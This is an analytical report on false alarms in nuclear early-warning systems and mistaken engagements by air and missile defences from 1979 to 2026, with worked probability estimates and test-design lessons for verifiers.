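| NORAD, 1979 | Test data reached live screens | Radar sites saw no missiles | 6 minutes | An attempt to get test data onto the live screens |
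| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | A chip altered outgoing messages | Sensors saw nothing and the displays disagreed | 3 minutes 12 seconds | Deliberate errors in outgoing messages |
| Oko, 1983 | Software took sunlight for rocket exhaust | The duty officer doubted so small an attack | Minutes, from memory | Observation through all seasons |

### Counting the alarms

NORAD and the other command posts discussed suspicious data in conferences at three levels. Duty officers held missile display conferences, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior officers, and a missile attack conference would have brought in the president. Hart and Goldwater report how many conferences were held over 18 months.

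| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The false alarm rate is undefined until someone specifies which decision the alarm feeds. A verifier gets 98 a year by counting possible threats, fewer than three by counting threat assessments, and none by counting calls to the president.

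Two of the threat assessments came from the 1979 and 1980 faults described above. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, received a call about it at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), the call made him wonder how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 a Soviet submarine fired four missiles in training, and one at first seemed to be heading for the United States. The sensors had detected a real launch, so the alarm was false only about the target.

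Even these small numbers are disputed. GAO also lists a threat assessment conference for 6 June 1980, but a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers kept the alarm below that level. This supports the senators' count. Records of computer faults were worse. NORAD's spokesmen thought that equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but nobody kept a log before June 1980, so a verifier can't calculate a failure rate from those incidents.

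### What launch on warning asks of a warning

The usual alternative to launch on warning is to ride out the attack, which means waiting until warheads have landed and then retaliating with whatever weapons survive. According to Wainstein and colleagues, American planners in the early 1960s expected their new missiles to ride out an attack in submarines or hardened silos, and so to depend less on warning than bombers did.

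More accurate missiles put missile silos in danger. Borning reports that half the warheads from the older American Titan II would land within 1,300 metres of their target, compared with 280 metres for a newer version of the Minuteman III. Soviet missiles improved similarly. A state that feared losing its silo-based missiles could fire them before the attack arrived.

A country that plans to launch its missiles before an attack lands needs a warning that is early as well as right. Satellites detect a launch quickly, but the BMEWS radars don't detect a land-based missile until about 15 minutes into a 30-minute flight. If sending the order and launching the missiles takes five minutes, a president who waits for the radars has about ten minutes to hear the evidence, decide and give the order. A missile from a nearby submarine would leave even less time. The National Security Archive quotes a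 passage in which Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, put the president's decision time at three to seven minutes.

The checks that stopped the false alarms took about as long. A check lasting three minutes and 12 seconds fits within that limit, but one lasting six minutes might not. A check lasting 15 to 20 minutes would use up all the warning BMEWS could give.

Unlike a land-based missile, a bomber can be recalled after its crew has started the engines or even taken off. Strategic Air Command's response in June 1980 was reversible in this way. The alarms of 1979 and 1980 therefore tested how the system handled minor, reversible precautions, and they are weaker evidence about how it would handle a launch.

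### How often a warning is right

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that the probability of a nuclear attack in any year is 0.001, that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives one false alarm a year.

- Correct warnings arrive at a rate of 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 a year.
- False alarms arrive at a rate of 1 a year.
- The share of warnings that are correct is 0.00099 / (0.00099 + 1), or about 0.1 per cent.

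A system that detects 99 attacks in 100 is therefore wrong in about 999 of every 1,000 warnings it gives. Even perfect detection would raise the share of correct warnings only from 0.099 to 0.1 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

If f is the number of false alarms a year, a warning is right 90 per cent of the time when

0.00099 / (0.00099 + f) = 0.9,

which gives f = 0.00011, or one false alarm in about 9,000 years. If a mistaken launch is 99 times as bad as a failure to launch, the firing threshold is 0.99, and the system may give only one false alarm in 100,000 years. Nobody could run a test long enough to show either rate directly.

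A warning is more likely to be correct in a crisis, as it was for the ship's gun in a battle, because an attack is more likely. Suppose that the probability of an attack during one tense week is 1 per cent, while false alarms still come at one a year, or about 0.019 a week. The share of correct warnings is then 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.019), or about a third. Two warnings in three are still false, but leaders who dismissed an alarm in a calm month could reasonably take the same alarm seriously in that week.

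This optimistically assumes that a crisis doesn't itself cause more false alarms. Forces on alert move more, and people's fears affect how they interpret what they see. Borning recounts one night in the 1956 Suez crisis when the American command in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets turned out to be swans, the fighters were part of an escort for Syria's president, the bomber had mechanical trouble, and the fleet was on a planned exercise. A general reportedly feared that the reports together might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for a massive nuclear attack.

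### Requiring two sensors to agree

The American system relied on both satellites and radars. Sunlight might cause a false alarm in a satellite's heat sensor, and the moon might cause one in a radar, but the two are unlikely to happen at the same time.

To see how much this can help, suppose the invented attack rate stays the same and each of two sensors gives one ten-minute false alarm a year. If the alarms are independent, they overlap only when one starts within ten minutes before or after the other, a 20-minute window in a year of about 526,000 minutes. Overlaps therefore happen about once in 26,000 years.

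If the sensors err independently, requiring both to agree lowers the detection rate slightly, to 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. A warning from both is then right about 96 per cent of the time.

If 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms have a common cause that also triggers the other sensor, both sensors give a false alarm together about once a century, and only about 9 per cent of joint warnings are right. To get back to 90 per cent, common causes would have to account for no more than about one false alarm in 14,000. The calculation now depends almost entirely on the common-cause rate, the figure for which engineers are likely to have the least data.

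The alarms of 1979 and 1980 show that a common cause can lie downstream of the sensors, since both faults were in equipment that handled data from all of them. Adding a third kind of sensor would not have protected against the chip failure. It helped that data from the satellites and from the radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles also went directly to all four main command posts, so officers could compare it with the version that came through NORAD. Data from the BMEWS radars went only to NORAD, which passed on the results.

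People and organisations can also be common causes. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the commander who judges whether an attack is under way separate from the one who responds to it. If one headquarters did both, a single mistaken belief could shape the assessment and the response.

A verifier who wants to use the figure of 26,000 years should therefore trace each signal from the antenna to the president's adviser and list everything the two paths share. The list would include power supplies, clocks, software libraries, maintenance crews and the designers' assumptions about what an attack would look like. GAO found that the computers in NORAD's mountain headquarters still lacked an uninterruptible power supply in 1981, years after it first asked for improvements.

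### Estimates of inadvertent nuclear war

People who study these incidents disagree about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater rejected any suggestion that the country had been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because people had caught the error at each step. Borning, a critic of launch on warning, agreed with them about those incidents. A column in Warrior Maven, a military news site, also calls claims of a near miss greatly exaggerated, and notes that no missile attack conference had ever taken place. GAO, however, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

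According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the political scientist Scott Sagan cautions against taking much comfort from the outcome. If a Soviet missile test had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations had been worse, officers might have launched bombers or gone further. A safety engineer writing in the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* credits the good outcomes mostly to very conservative engineering, and worries that future designers will abandon it for newer techniques.

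Numerical estimates differ even more, partly because they measure different things. The physicist Richard Garwin, whom Borning quotes, calculated the chance that random electrical noise would imitate a launch code. With a 20-digit code and 1,000 random signals a minute, that would happen about once in 190 billion years. Borning accepts the arithmetic but calls the result misleading, because it leaves out everything else that could go wrong. For example, the calculation doesn't include a president sending a valid code after a false warning.

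In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, counted three events in 50 years that might have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and assumed that a third of such events would do so. He then gave each of two further steps, the use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war, a probability between 10 and 50 per cent. These probabilities are judgements, since neither step has ever happened in such a crisis. Multiplied together, his figures put the chance of full-scale war at between two in 10,000 and five in 1,000 each year.

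*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk by combining the rate of false alarms with the probability that leaders would mistake one for an attack and launch. The estimate depends heavily on whether such a launch is assumed to be possible in calm periods or only in a crisis, and the uncertainty ranges span more than a factor of 100.

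A simple version of their approach shows why the range is so wide:

launches by mistake per year = serious alarms per year × share that nobody refutes in time × share of those to which leaders respond by launching.

The record for 1979 and 1980 gives about 2.7 threat assessments a year for the first term. Suppose people fail to refute one in 1,000 of them in time, and leaders launch in one in ten of those cases. There would then be one mistaken launch in about 3,700 years. If people fail to refute one in 50, there would be one in about 185 years. Four threat assessments that all ended safely are too few to distinguish between these rates, because even at one in 50 there would be a 92 per cent chance that people would refute all four in time.

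Based on these estimates, the risk in any one year was probably small, but nobody has shown that it was small enough for a system that would stay in service for decades. Garwin's figure doesn't belong in that comparison because it covers only one unlikely route to a launch.

### Perimeter

In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, another way to retaliate. Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them and cut their communications before they could give an order. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a semi-automatic nuclear strike under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders. A few officers in a deep bunker could then launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos.

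Accounts that draw on interviews with former Soviet officers add an earlier step. The leadership would switch the system on in a crisis, which gave the bunker crew permission in advance. In that version, a launch requires four things together:

1. The leaders have activated the system.
2. Sensors report nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. The bunker has lost contact with the leadership.
4. The officers on duty send the command rockets.

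The system waits for explosions, so it is not launch on warning. It could even reduce the pressure to launch on a warning, since leaders who trust it to retaliate after their deaths can wait.

The four conditions partly depend on one another, because leaders would activate the system in the kind of crisis that makes the other conditions more likely. One accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre could both trigger the sensors and cut the communication lines. The officers would then be the last check, in a bunker with little evidence except the sensor readings and the loss of contact. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer who studied the system, was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

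The public accounts of Perimeter are uncertain. They come from memoirs and interviews, and don't establish exactly which sensors the system used or whether the officers could refuse. The National Security Archive thought Perimeter may have operated as late as the early 1990s, and that only Russian declassification could clarify how it developed. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said it was still on duty but didn't publish a design. A verifier could use Perimeter as an example of how to combine conditions, but should not rely on any claim about how well it works.

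### Keep the option, or remove the need for it

The main argument for keeping launch on warning is deterrence. General Ellis of SAC told Congress that it was a useful option because the enemy "cannot be certain it will not be used". An attacker who expects to destroy missiles in their silos must consider that the silos may be empty. On this view, the option is worth having even if no president ever launches on a warning, and a president can always decide to wait. The other argument is military: a missile destroyed in its silo can't retaliate.

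Blair doubted that launch on warning was only an option. In testimony that Borning quotes, he said American forces were "operationally geared for launch on warning" because commanders had little confidence that they could absorb an attack and then respond. If plans, training and communications all assume a quick launch, a president who wants to wait may find that nobody has prepared for a delay.

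As a compromise, Garwin proposed launching about 50 Minuteman missiles unarmed and arming them in flight only on a further coded command. He would have enabled this scheme only if American submarines became vulnerable. It would leave most of the force in its silos and give leaders a few more minutes. Borning objects that the scheme relied on satellites alone, giving up the radar check, and that Soviet officers would see 50 missiles coming without knowing they were unarmed. The satellite sensors were redundant, but sensors of one kind are likely to share more causes of failure than a satellite and a radar do.

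Others would remove the need to decide whether to launch on a warning. One method is de-alerting, which means changing weapons so that they take hours or days to launch instead of minutes, for example by storing warheads away from their missiles. A false alarm that lasts six minutes then can't cause a launch, however convincing it is. If a missile took six hours to launch, people would refute nearly all false alarms in time.

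The usual objection to taking missiles off alert is that a crisis could start a race to restore them. If both states have stored their warheads, the first to put them back gains an advantage, and each may rush because it suspects that the other has begun. Each would also need to verify that the other's missiles were off alert. These objections are strongest when each side depends on the de-alerted missiles to retaliate, and much weaker when submarines at sea could retaliate anyway, because a head start with land-based missiles would then gain the attacker little.

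Borning attributes the pressure to launch on warning to reliance on weapons and command posts at fixed, known locations. That suggests moving the deterrent to places an attacker can't find. Blair's testimony suggests that the command system has to survive as well, since submarines are of limited use for retaliation if nobody is left to send them an order. A state that solved both problems would lose much less by waiting, which would raise the firing threshold further.

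The Soviet Union had a harder choice than the United States, because it kept more of its nuclear weapons in silos and so stood to lose more by waiting. But even a government that considered a mistaken launch only nine times as bad as a failure to launch would need a warning that was right 90 per cent of the time. In the invented example, that means no more than one false alarm in about 9,000 years. The American system had at least three false alarms serious enough for a threat assessment conference in the nine months from October 1979 to June 1980. The case for removing the need to decide on a warning is therefore stronger than the case for keeping the option to launch on one, at least for a state whose submarines and command system could survive an attack.

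## Wrong engagements by air and missile defences

Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, so there is no such launch to study. Air and missile defences fire far more often. When they shoot down an airliner or a friendly jet, or let a missile through, investigators can examine the wreckage and recordings and interview the people on duty. They can often work out which step between the radar echo and the weapon release failed, which suggests how a tester might have found the fault beforehand.

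### Dhahran, 1991: a clock error of a third of a second

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there never fired. This was a failure to engage rather than a wrong engagement, but GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces it to a software fault, which it describes in detail.

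When Patriot's radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the software predicts where it will be when the radar next looks. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a window around that position. The software classifies an object inside this window as a Scud. It predicts the position from the object's speed and the time since the last detection, which it measures with its clock.

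The clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits (0.000110011001100…), much as a third does in decimal, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, worked out that the stored value kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest:

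- The stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), which is too small by about one part in a million.
- In 100 hours the clock counted 3,600,000 tenths of a second.
- The converted time was therefore short by 3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds.
- At 2,000 metres a second, a missile travels 687 metres in that time.

GAO's table gives the same 687 metres, but the report's text gives the Scud's speed as Mach 5, or about 1,680 metres a second, which would make the shift about 575 metres. Israeli crews had measured a shift of 20 per cent of the window after eight hours. The table lists the shift at eight hours as 55 metres, so the window was about 275 metres across. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent of the window.

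| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the window | Share of its width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m | 250% |

Skeel noticed that rounding alone can't explain this. Tracking uses the difference between two clock times, and if both are short by one part in a million, so is the difference. For two radar measurements a second apart, the window would move by about two millimetres.

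According to Skeel, programmers had modified 20-year-old code to cope with fast ballistic missiles and had added a more accurate routine for converting the time, but they inserted it in only some of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The software then took a time converted by the new routine and subtracted one converted by the old routine, which left the whole 0.3433-second error in the result. If he is right, the partial correction was worse than none, because it kept the errors from cancelling. GAO doesn't mention this correction, and Skeel doesn't name an informant, but GAO's account doesn't explain why the errors failed to cancel.

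Short tests could not have shown the fault, because restarting the system set its clock back to zero. The Army had designed Patriot to run for a few hours at one site in Europe and then move. A thousand one-hour tests would each have ended with the window 7 metres off, and none would have shown the error at 100 hours. An engineer could have tested for that error without running the system for 100 hours, by setting the clock's count to 3,600,000, simulating a Scud and watching where the window went. Searching the code for every time conversion would also have found the mixture of routines.

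The Army had most of what it needed to prevent the miss. It received the Israeli data on 11 February and released corrected software on the 16th, but the software didn't reach Dhahran until the 26th, the day after the attack. On the 21st the Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Extrapolating from the Israeli data would have given them a limit of 20 hours, but they had not done this. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Restarting it would have taken 60 to 90 seconds and removed the error.

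American commanders had also decided against attaching data recorders to their own batteries, for fear that the recorders would shut the system down.

Even with an accurate clock, Patriot might not have saved the barracks. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how well the system performed against Scuds in that war.

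### Two friendly aircraft, 2003

Twelve years later, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews fired at two friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, explains that Patriot's task was to shoot down ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

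On the night of 22 March 2003 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, a symbol on a Patriot battery's display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent a coded identification friend or foe (IFF) radio query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen in the Tornado.

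The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight profile and its failure to answer. The classification rules were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and an aircraft descending to land fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments didn't show. Ground crew had tested the equipment successfully before the engines started. The battery could send an encrypted query, but it lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. The board thought the missing codes made the accident more likely, although a power failure might well have prevented replies to both queries.

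The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and knew little about other air traffic. The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

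American investigators were more lenient. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) attributes the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and reports that the crew followed the existing rules. The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement but listed those rules among eight contributory factors. The British view is more useful to a verifier because it points to a failure of validation, since the crew and the software both did what the rules required. A tester could have found the problem by flying friendly aircraft along their planned landing routes with IFF switched off and recording how Patriot classified them.

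Eleven days later, on 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18 was flying back to its carrier from near Karbala in Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on a US Central Command summary. One Patriot battery reported the jet to a command centre as an Iraqi missile, and the centre marked its path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the jet as a missile and concluded that the battery itself was the target. Each crew's report made the others more confident. The centre's staff believed they "had to quickly launch a countermissile", according to investigators quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, and ordered two missiles fired. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

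Central Command did not explain in its summary why both batteries mistook a jet for a much faster missile. If both used the same radar and the same rules, their errors could have had a common cause, and the second battery's report would have added almost no evidence that the jet was a missile. A tester could feed the same recorded track to several batteries and count how often they make the same mistake.

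The Defense Science Board looked at the whole campaign and criticised three things:

- The encrypted IFF query "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, early-warning aircraft and warships shared much less information than people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, but this campaign involved nine missile engagements amid 41,000 friendly sorties.

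When real threats are that rare, even a very good classifier will be wrong in a large share of its warnings, as in the nuclear case. Patriot crews engaged nine real missiles and two friendly jets, so nearly one in five of their targets was friendly. The panel asked for operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people on board, although the ship's sensors had recorded the flight correctly. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield with both civil and military traffic. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, which destroyed it nine miles from the ship.

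Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The Vincennes' crew misread data from Aegis, the ship's combat system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, a secondary account, compares the ship's data tapes with what people in its combat information centre reported.

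| | In the recordings | In the crew's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending, perhaps to attack |
| Speed | Slow, increasing gradually | That of a fighter |
| Identification reply | Mode III, which airliners use | Mode II, with a code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The airliner was in the air for about seven minutes, and the captain of the Vincennes knew of it as a possible threat for a little under four. The crew of a nearby American ship, USS Sides, also tracked it, judged it non-hostile and turned to other matters seconds before the Vincennes fired. People could therefore read this kind of data correctly in the time available, at least on a ship that was not exchanging fire with gunboats.

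Admiral William Crowe said the captain never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The lack of such evidence is a weaker reason to fire than evidence of an attack, because it makes a threat more likely only if a harmless aircraft would normally have provided that evidence. Investigators also faulted an officer for not properly verifying the information he passed to the captain. The U.S. Department of Defense approved Fogarty's findings but withdrew one administrative censure.

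Aegis displayed altitude as a number, so operators had to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. An up or down arrow beside the number would have made this comparison unnecessary. The readings were correct, so checking them would not have revealed the problem. To find it, testers would have needed to put crews in a simulated gun battle, send an airliner climbing towards them and ask whether it was climbing or descending. Experiments on automation bias use similar methods.

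### Ukraine International Airlines flight 752, 2020

Early on 8 January 2020 Iran fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq, and its air defences prepared for a counter-attack. That morning a Revolutionary Guards unit near Tehran fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 shortly after take-off, killing all 176 people on board. Iran took several days to admit responsibility and said that the unit had mistaken the airliner for an American missile.

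Iran's civil aviation organisation published a factual report that July. Binnie (2020) reports for the defence publication Janes that the unit's radar was misaligned by 107 degrees, so the operator saw the airliner in the wrong direction. Somebody had failed to follow the procedure for aligning the radar, and this error "initiated a hazard chain", as quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet* also cites failed communication, and WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020) adds a decision to fire without authorisation. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, had said in January that the operator had ten seconds to decide.

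A misaligned radar shifts every bearing by the same angle and leaves distance, height and speed unchanged. An airliner on its normal departure route then appears on a course where the operator has no reason to expect one. The crew could easily find the error before going on alert by comparing the displayed position of one known airliner with its position on the airport's radar. An error of 107 degrees would be obvious.

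There are good reasons to doubt that this account is complete. The aircraft's height and speed should still have suggested a climbing airliner, and misalignment doesn't explain why the operator fired without permission. The reported figures also vary. Binnie notes that the July report gives the false bearing as 52 degrees in the text and 56 on a map. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, a Canadian analysis, says Iran's final report, issued in March 2021, puts the misalignment at 105 degrees. SBS's *Iran says 'human error' to blame for downing of Ukrainian passenger plane* reports that a senior Ukrainian official called Iran's account "not particularly credible" because it had changed so often.

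Canada, which lost many citizens and residents on the flight, set up its own forensic team. The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* finds no evidence that anyone planned the attack, but puts much of the blame on Iran's civil and military authorities, who left the airspace open to airliners on a night when they expected to be bombed. A verifier can treat the misaligned radar as a plausible fault worth testing for, but not as an established cause like the clock error at Dhahran, because GAO could inspect Patriot's code, while outsiders have had to rely on Iran's account of its own launcher.

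### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On 22 December 2024 local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The jet's two crew members ejected and survived. Within about a minute the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind it. The cruiser's crew had also targeted a third jet but didn't fire. The Navy published a redacted investigation a year later.

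That evening the Truman's aircraft had attacked the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than expected. The Gettysburg's crew believed all the friendly jets had landed. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that two jets still in the air appeared as "unknown". The crew then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

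Several sources of information that could have corrected the mistake had failed or were unavailable:

- The ship's IFF equipment had been failing intermittently, and the people on watch didn't know it wasn't working.
- Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m.
- The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land.
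- An early-warning aircraft overhead had trouble with its own radar.

The last two details, and the crew's ignorance of the IFF fault, come from The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. These failures had different causes, but they became a single problem because the crew thought IFF and Link 16 were working and so took a jet's silence as a sign that it was not a friend.

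Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. Marine Corps Times quotes the finding that the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. An order within the first minute might have stopped the second missile.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official statement, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists the causes as too little joint training, too little "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. But a Navy officer told The War Zone and other outlets that the IFF problem was partly a software fault found "across the board", not only on cruisers. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis. Investigators still held the captain responsible, judging his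 decision wrong given all the information available to him.

These explanations are compatible, because better training would have helped the crew to question a display that the software had made unreliable. But a tester can catch the equipment fault more easily than the gap in training. At the start of each watch, someone could query an aircraft known to be friendly and confirm that it appears as a friend. After the Tornado's loss in 2003, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended a similar check for every aircraft after take-off. Software could also raise an alert whenever the number of IFF replies drops sharply while friendly aircraft are in the air.

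### The faults compared

The table sorts the cases by fault. Some appear more than once, since most had several causes.

| Fault | Cases | A test that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Dhahran: truncated clock conversion | Simulate a Scud with the clock already at 100 hours |
| Classification rule | Tornado: a landing aircraft fitted the rules for a missile. F/A-18 in 2003: two batteries identified a jet as a missile, for unexplained reasons | Run recordings of friendly flights through the software with no IFF replies |
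| Set-up | Flight 752, in Iran's account: misaligned radar. Tornado: missing IFF codes at the battery | Check the position and label of one known aircraft before going on alert |
| Interface | Vincennes: the crew took a climb for a descent. Gettysburg: the watch didn't know that IFF had failed | Put crews under pressure with recorded tracks, or switch off equipment and see whether they notice |
| Communications | Tornado: equipment still in transit. Flight 752: no authorisation. Gettysburg: Link 16 outages | Cut the links in an exercise and count the friendly aircraft that crews label as threats |
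| Use outside the tested conditions | Dhahran: 100 hours of running in a system meant for a few. Both aircraft in 2003: few missiles among thousands of friendly flights | Test at the longest running time and with the traffic expected in the actual campaign |

Only the arithmetic fault lay entirely in the software, and even that did no harm until the Army ran Patriot for much longer than its designers had intended. Most of the other tests involve friendly aircraft and broken equipment, which a test programme built around shooting down targets could easily omit.

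In all five wrong engagements, a person decided to fire. These cases can't show how often human approval fails, because there is seldom an inquiry when a crew correctly holds fire.

People also misidentify aircraft without this kind of software. Danish soldiers guarding Ukrainian pilots fired at what they took for a drone at the Borris training area on 28 September 2025. They first said they had fired about ten minutes after an airliner passed. AFP, in Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*, describes a revised report in which the Danish military accepts that the soldiers may have fired as the airliner passed at 2,800 metres. The military has not established that anyone aimed at the airliner.

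### When a slower decision would have cost lives

The Patriot batteries that shot down two allied jets in 2003 also protected people. Crews fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board counts eight of these engagements as certain successes and the ninth as probable, and no missile killed anyone or did any damage. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that six more missiles were heading for places that didn't need defending, and that the crews let them fall. The software's prediction of where a missile will land can therefore prevent unnecessary shots as well as prompt necessary ones.

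These missiles left little time for a human check. A missile with a range of 150 kilometres, the limit the United Nations had set for Iraq, takes about three minutes to reach its target, ignoring air resistance. NORAD took six minutes, about twice as long, to resolve its false alarm of November 1979. Nobody can say how many people the nine missiles would have killed, but the missile that got through at Dhahran killed 28.

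The Defense Science Board cautions that the missiles of 2003 were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, didn't break up in flight. The case for automatic operation is still strong against ballistic missiles, whose speed and path normally distinguish them from aircraft. It is weaker against anti-radiation missiles, because a jet coming in to land can resemble one. The system could fire at ballistic missiles unless the crew intervened, but require their approval for each shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile. That might have saved the Tornado, if the missile crew had also been trained to wait. It would probably not have saved the F/A-18, which both the software and the operators misidentified as a ballistic missile.

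Fast decisions also don't help against threats that the sensors miss. In the 2026 war with Iran, American and allied forces faced hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones and intercepted most of them, according to an Army report quoted in KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*. But on 1 March a drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. No radar had detected it and no alarm had sounded.

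*Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that soldiers in Kuwait had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. when a loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9.38. They took off their helmets and went back to work, and the drone struck about 20 minutes later. The Army concluded that it had made every effort to protect them, though some soldiers disputed this in sworn statements. The published parts of the report on the attack don't establish why the radar failed to detect the drone. If the all-clear relied on the absence of a warning, it was only as reliable as the radar's ability to detect a drone, so a verifier needs to measure how often the system misses small, low targets before anyone relies on a lack of warnings.

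## How much testing can show

A tester measures how often an air defence system misses drones or fires at airliners by running it many times and counting the errors. A good system will often make none. Zero errors in ten million trials is much stronger evidence of reliability than zero in ten, so a verifier needs to know what error rate each result would support.

### The rule of three

Suppose the system makes an error with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without an error is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A large p makes a long clean run very unlikely, so statisticians by convention reject any p that would produce the run less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest p that remains satisfies

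(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n.

If software completes n trials without an error, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its error probability is about 3/n. The 99 per cent bound is about 4.6/n.

| Error probability to rule out | Clean trials for 95% | Clean trials for 99% | Time for 95% at one live firing a week |
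|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 6 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 57 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 57,000 years |

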